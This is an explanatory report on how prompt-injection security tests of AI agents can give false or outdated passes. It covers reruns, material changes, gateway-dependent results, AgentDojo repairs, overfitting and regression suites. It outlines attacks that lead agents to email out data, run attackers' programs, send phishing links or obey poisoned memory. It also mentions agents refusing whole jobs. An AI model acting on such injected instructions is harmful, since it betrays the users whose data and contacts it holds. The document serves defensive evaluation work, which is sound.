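Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only while preparing files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious. The first search shows that finding nothing in the records can also be a false pass if the search left out the relevant files.

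Reviews can also reveal more ordinary faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on 6,390 transcripts, in which researchers found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems. A security suite could record either as a pass, because an agent that refuses the whole job or can't operate its tools won't send the email.

### What an independent rerun would settle

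An outsider with the saved trace can reapply the scoring rule. This would reveal a wrong verdict or an altered rule, but any mistake in the trace would carry over into the new verdict. SWE-bench's maintainers publish logs of the agents on their leaderboard, so when users discovered that some agents could read future fixes in a project's history, others could use them to measure how much this had affected the rankings.

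The outsider can learn more by rerunning the test on the same version of the assistant. They can confirm that the planted document reaches the assistant, and monitor the mail server directly instead of relying on the assistant's trace. Running the test on a deliberately vulnerable agent as well would show whether it can produce a fail result. If the assistant's trace doesn't match the activity on the mail server, the outsider has found either a false pass or a logging fault, and can usually tell which.

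A failed rerun doesn't by itself prove that the original pass was false, because an assistant that leaks only occasionally can pass the vendor's test and fail an outsider's. The two sets of results conflict only if the difference is too large for chance to explain. Tests of ordinary code are easier to settle. If a gate refused an email in the vendor's test but allows the identical call in a rerun under the same rules and conditions, one of the records is wrong or the two systems were not the same.

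## How long a pass stays valid

A genuine pass applies to the assistant as it was on the day of the test. After that, its developers may change the instructions, a supplier may change a tool, and attackers may find new methods. The developers also have time to learn what the tests contain.

### Changes to the system

In its July 2026 filing, AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to define "material change" and link it to retesting. It proposed a definition that covers any change that could reasonably alter a system's risk, the effectiveness of a control or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. Its examples are changes to:

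- the model, its provider, its fine-tuning or its safety settings
- system prompts, policies, retrieval sources or guardrails
- data sources and the sensitivity of the data
- tools, connected systems or external communications
- identities, permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds
- memory, autonomy or delegation to other agents
- monitoring, logging or human oversight
- hosting or an important supplier
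- the scale, customers or intended use
- the threats the system faces, including new incidents and newly discovered capabilities

The last item means that a pass can expire even if nobody has changed the assistant. A full retest after every change on this list would be impractical, so AIUC generally prefers to repeat only the tests that a change affects. The institution first has to show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system.

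Suppose the office assistant passed all its tests last month and has since gained a calendar tool, which reads incoming invitations and sends new ones. The gate, the document server and the model have not changed.

| Last month's result | Status now |
|---|---|
| The gate refused an email to an unlisted address | Still counts, if email still goes through the gate |
| The document server rejected malformed MCP messages | Still counts |
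| The assistant ignored the planted document in 300 runs | Rerun, because the model now also reads the calendar tool's description |
| Adaptive attackers succeeded in two of 20 campaigns | The two attacks still count as known weaknesses, but the rate needs a new test |
| No test involved invitations | Needs new tests of invitations as a way in and as a way out |

The team can compare the gate's code, rules and connections with last month's to show that the change didn't affect it. They can't show this for the model, because any text in its input may influence what it does. Most of the tests that take little effort to run therefore remain valid after the change, but the ones that take more work need repeating.

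AIUC's own standard is less specific than its advice to the Board. Under requirement E004, vendors must list the changes that need formal approval and internal testing. Its examples include a new model, a major edit to the instructions and a shift of 10% in either direction on the vendor's evaluations, but not a new tool. Adding the calendar might not change the score, since none of the old tests uses it. The threshold is also too coarse for rare failures, because if an assistant's leak rate rose from 1% to 9%, its score would fall by only eight percentage points.

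The vendor may not know about a change. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes MCP tools that seem harmless at first and later start stealing data or manipulating other tools. One such tool offered a random fact of the day. AIUC-1 lists monitoring of tool definitions for unauthorised changes as an optional control. This would catch a change to a tool's description, but not a change in its behaviour if the description stayed the same. The standard's quarterly tests might catch that, but up to three months after the change.

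Some changes introduce a risk that the old suite cannot test. If the assistant gains a memory, an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in another. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" form, the code runs only during the visit that delivers it, while in the "stored" form, the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors. AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool results during a single task, so they resemble the reflected form. A team that added a memory and reran all of AgentDojo could get a perfect score without testing the new risk.

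*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a test's record state the versions, the permissions and the exact trust boundary. Without these details, nobody can tell what has changed since the test.

### Passes that depend on a gateway

A pass may also depend on a part of the system that the testers didn't consider. *Beyond Identity Governance* warns that if a gateway hides a weakness in the application behind it, confidence in the result "collapses when gateway configurations change".

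For example, the company that runs the office assistant might put a gateway in front of its document server. The server mishandles a certain kind of malformed request, but the gateway blocks it, so a test sent through the gateway passes. Six months later, a network engineer relaxes the blocking rule to let a partner company connect. The server is now exposed, although neither its code nor the assistant has changed. The engineer may not know that the test result depended on the rule.

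A gateway may hide some weaknesses and leave others exposed, as the one in the preprint did, so a team has to find out which of its passes depend on the gateway.

CLS Labs' *NIST AI RMF Playbook Contribution* (2026) describes a similar problem with hosting. In the lab's tests, attacks never succeeded against a model on a provider's serverless endpoint, where the provider runs the model on demand. When the lab tested the same model on a dedicated deployment, the breach rate was 27.8%. CLS Labs attributes the difference to an undocumented safety filter that the provider applied only to the serverless service. A customer who moved from the serverless service to a dedicated deployment would have lost this protection without knowing it existed. This is one small lab's own account, but it shows why hosting belongs on AIUC's list.

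Testers can check whether a pass depends on a particular layer by repeating the same attacks with different layers in place. Red Hat (2026) sent 91 prompts to an agent with no added controls, then to one with a sandbox and restricted network access, and then to one that also had a classifier to screen for injections. If an attack fails only in the last configuration, the pass depends on the classifier, and the team should rerun that test whenever it changes the classifier. Testing three configurations takes three times as many runs as testing one. Logging the gate's decisions takes less work and shows which calls the gate blocked, but not what the application would have done with them.

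A gateway rule may stop protecting an application even if the rule itself doesn't change. Guan (2026) studied how the operation checked by agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agents, can differ from the one the service behind it receives, for example when the gateway translates between protocols or reuses a session. An update to the gateway or the service could introduce such a difference, so a team should rerun the gateway's tests after updates to either one, as well as after rule changes.

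### Repairs and additions to AgentDojo

A suite can also become less useful because its faults go unfixed, or because the harms it covers are no longer the ones that matter most. According to NIST, CAISI's staff spent several days on both problems before running their hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and added three kinds of harmful task: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out large amounts of the user's data (such as every file in their cloud storage), and emailing personalised phishing links to the people the user was due to meet.

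The agent frequently complied with all three kinds. It had been one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's original attacks, and those results were accurate for the tasks they covered, but they did not show that an injection could make the agent run an attacker's program. Some of the agent's poor performance may have been due to new attack wording, which CAISI was also developing, but the original suite would have missed these failures either way.

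Bugs in a test suite also distort its scores until they are fixed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's details. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. GPT-4o with the Spotlighting defence completed about 66% of user tasks under attack, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks were impossible.

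Scoring rules may need correcting too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed score attacks mainly by strict matching, for example of a function call. It argues that this misses many successful attacks and so understates their success rate. It also criticises tasks in which the agent's next step depends only on the user's first request, not on what the agent discovers along the way. Attackers can succeed on such tasks with ready-made text, so the tasks don't represent attacks that adapt to the situation.

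New tasks can have their own faults. Hofer and colleagues explain that AgentDojo checks for one such fault by giving the agent the attacker's task directly, as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it during an attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

All these improvements make old and new scores harder to compare. If a better scoring rule catches leaks that the old rule missed, the pass rate will fall even though the agent is no worse. Two papers that report scores on the same benchmark may also have used different tests. *Bad Memory* gives AgentDojo's original size as 629 security tests, while Hofer and colleagues reported more than 900 in 2026.

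### A pass rate that rose from 72% to 100%

When developers rerun a suite after each round of fixes, the pass rate usually rises, as it did over the three runs in *Beyond Identity Governance*. The preprint attributes that rise to real security improvements that came from testing the right layer of the system.

The type of test supports this explanation. The preprint is about tests of protocols, and protocol software is largely ordinary code. *Agent Security RFI*, a comment to NIST, explains that programmers can find a flaw in such code line by line, patch it and confirm the patch by testing. Even after an AI agent is retrained, however, it is hard to confirm that a weakness has gone or that the fix works in other contexts. A rise to 100% is therefore better evidence of security for a protocol server than it would be for the model behind the office assistant.

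The other explanation is that the developers fitted the system to the tests. They could see which tests failed, and they kept changing the system until all of them passed. If a test sends seven malformed messages, a developer can pass it by repairing the code that reads messages or by adding a rule that rejects only those seven. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Sophos notes that security patches are often narrower than the problem they are meant to solve, and may close the reported path while leaving a neighbouring one open.

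The rise from 72% to 100% fits both explanations, and both could be partly true. The suite was also growing rapidly at the time, so if the three runs used different versions, their percentages are not directly comparable. A server that passed every test in the preprint could fail some tests added later without having become less secure.

New tests, written by people who had no part in the fixes, would show whether the improvement is real. Testers would run them on the system as it was before the fixes and as it is now. If the repaired version does much better, the improvement is real. If the two versions do about equally well, the fixes probably worked only against the published tests. Testing the old version matters because a low score for the repaired one might only mean that the new tests are harder.

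A defence that works on its developers' own tasks can fail on tasks from elsewhere. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) presents a defence that reduced the attack success rate on Grok-4 to 0.9% on the developers' tasks, but the rate with the same defence was 47.3% on tasks from AgentDojo. The defence relied on the model to write a safety flag that software could read, and Grok-4 rarely wrote a readable one in AgentDojo's banking and travel tasks. The defence did work on the AgentDojo tasks with two other models, which had a combined attack success rate of 2.5%.

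### New, secret and generated tests

Replacing tests often is one way to keep them from becoming outdated. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the Gray Swan competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. Developers would then have little time to fit their systems to any one set of scenarios, but the results of different rounds would be hard to compare. In the first competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools and 2.5% on coding agents, so a round with more coding scenarios could have a lower overall rate even if no model had improved. The organisers also want to balance the types of scenario and test models with and without extended reasoning. These changes are sensible, but they would make comparisons with the first round even harder.

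Running the same attacks on different models allows a more direct comparison. The organisers also reran their saved attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is still biased towards the newer model, because the organisers had chosen attacks that worked on at least one of the competition's models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had written any of them for Gemini 3 Pro.

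Testers can keep making this kind of comparison for longer if they use held-out tests (tests that a system's developers don't see), such as the attacks that Gray Swan's organisers keep private. As long as the tests stay secret and unchanged, testers can use them on one version after another. But outsiders can't check the attacks for bugs like those in AgentDojo, so they have to trust the organisers.

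The organisers made an exception to secrecy by giving each participating AI company the attacks on its own models, so that it could improve those models. That is a good use of the data, but those attacks are no longer held out from the companies that most need testing. If a company's next model resists them, the result has the same two explanations as the preprint's 100%. Secret attacks also become outdated. Google DeepMind's researchers found that attacks from this competition now rarely work on the newest models, so a perfect score on them would be weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

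"Held-out" means something slightly different in CAISI's experiment, where the red team set aside some user tasks while it developed its attacks. Setting tasks aside doesn't prevent developers from fitting their agent to the attacks once they have seen them.

A third response is to generate new attacks for each test, as AutoDojo does. The user tasks, the attacker's goals and the scoring rule can stay the same, so more of the test remains comparable than with a new competition. But the result then depends on the attacking model, so a score can fall because the attacker improved, even if the target didn't change. Testers could avoid this by always using the same attacking model and budget, but an attacker that never improves will eventually become as outdated as a fixed list of attacks.

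In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum asks for repeatable methods that measure resistance to prompt injection consistently. None of these approaches fully does that while keeping up with attackers. A team can partly achieve both by running an old test set and a new one on the same version of its agent, as CAISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The old set allows comparison with earlier versions, and the new set gives a better idea of current risk.

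### What old regression tests still detect

A regression suite can detect an old failure without new attacks. Each saved attack has worked at least once, and if it works again after a change, the weakness is back. This is true even if the developers know the attack well or originally fixed the assistant to pass that test.

But detecting the failure may take several runs. Dziemian and colleagues found that some saved attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on before. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. If a returning weakness lets an attack through half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, and five runs have about a 3% chance.

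Old attacks are most useful for detecting a change that reverses much of the security progress made since they were written. Of the competition's saved attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL. If the office assistant's developers switched from Claude to Qwen to save money, a test suite that had passed for months would fail the first time they reran it.
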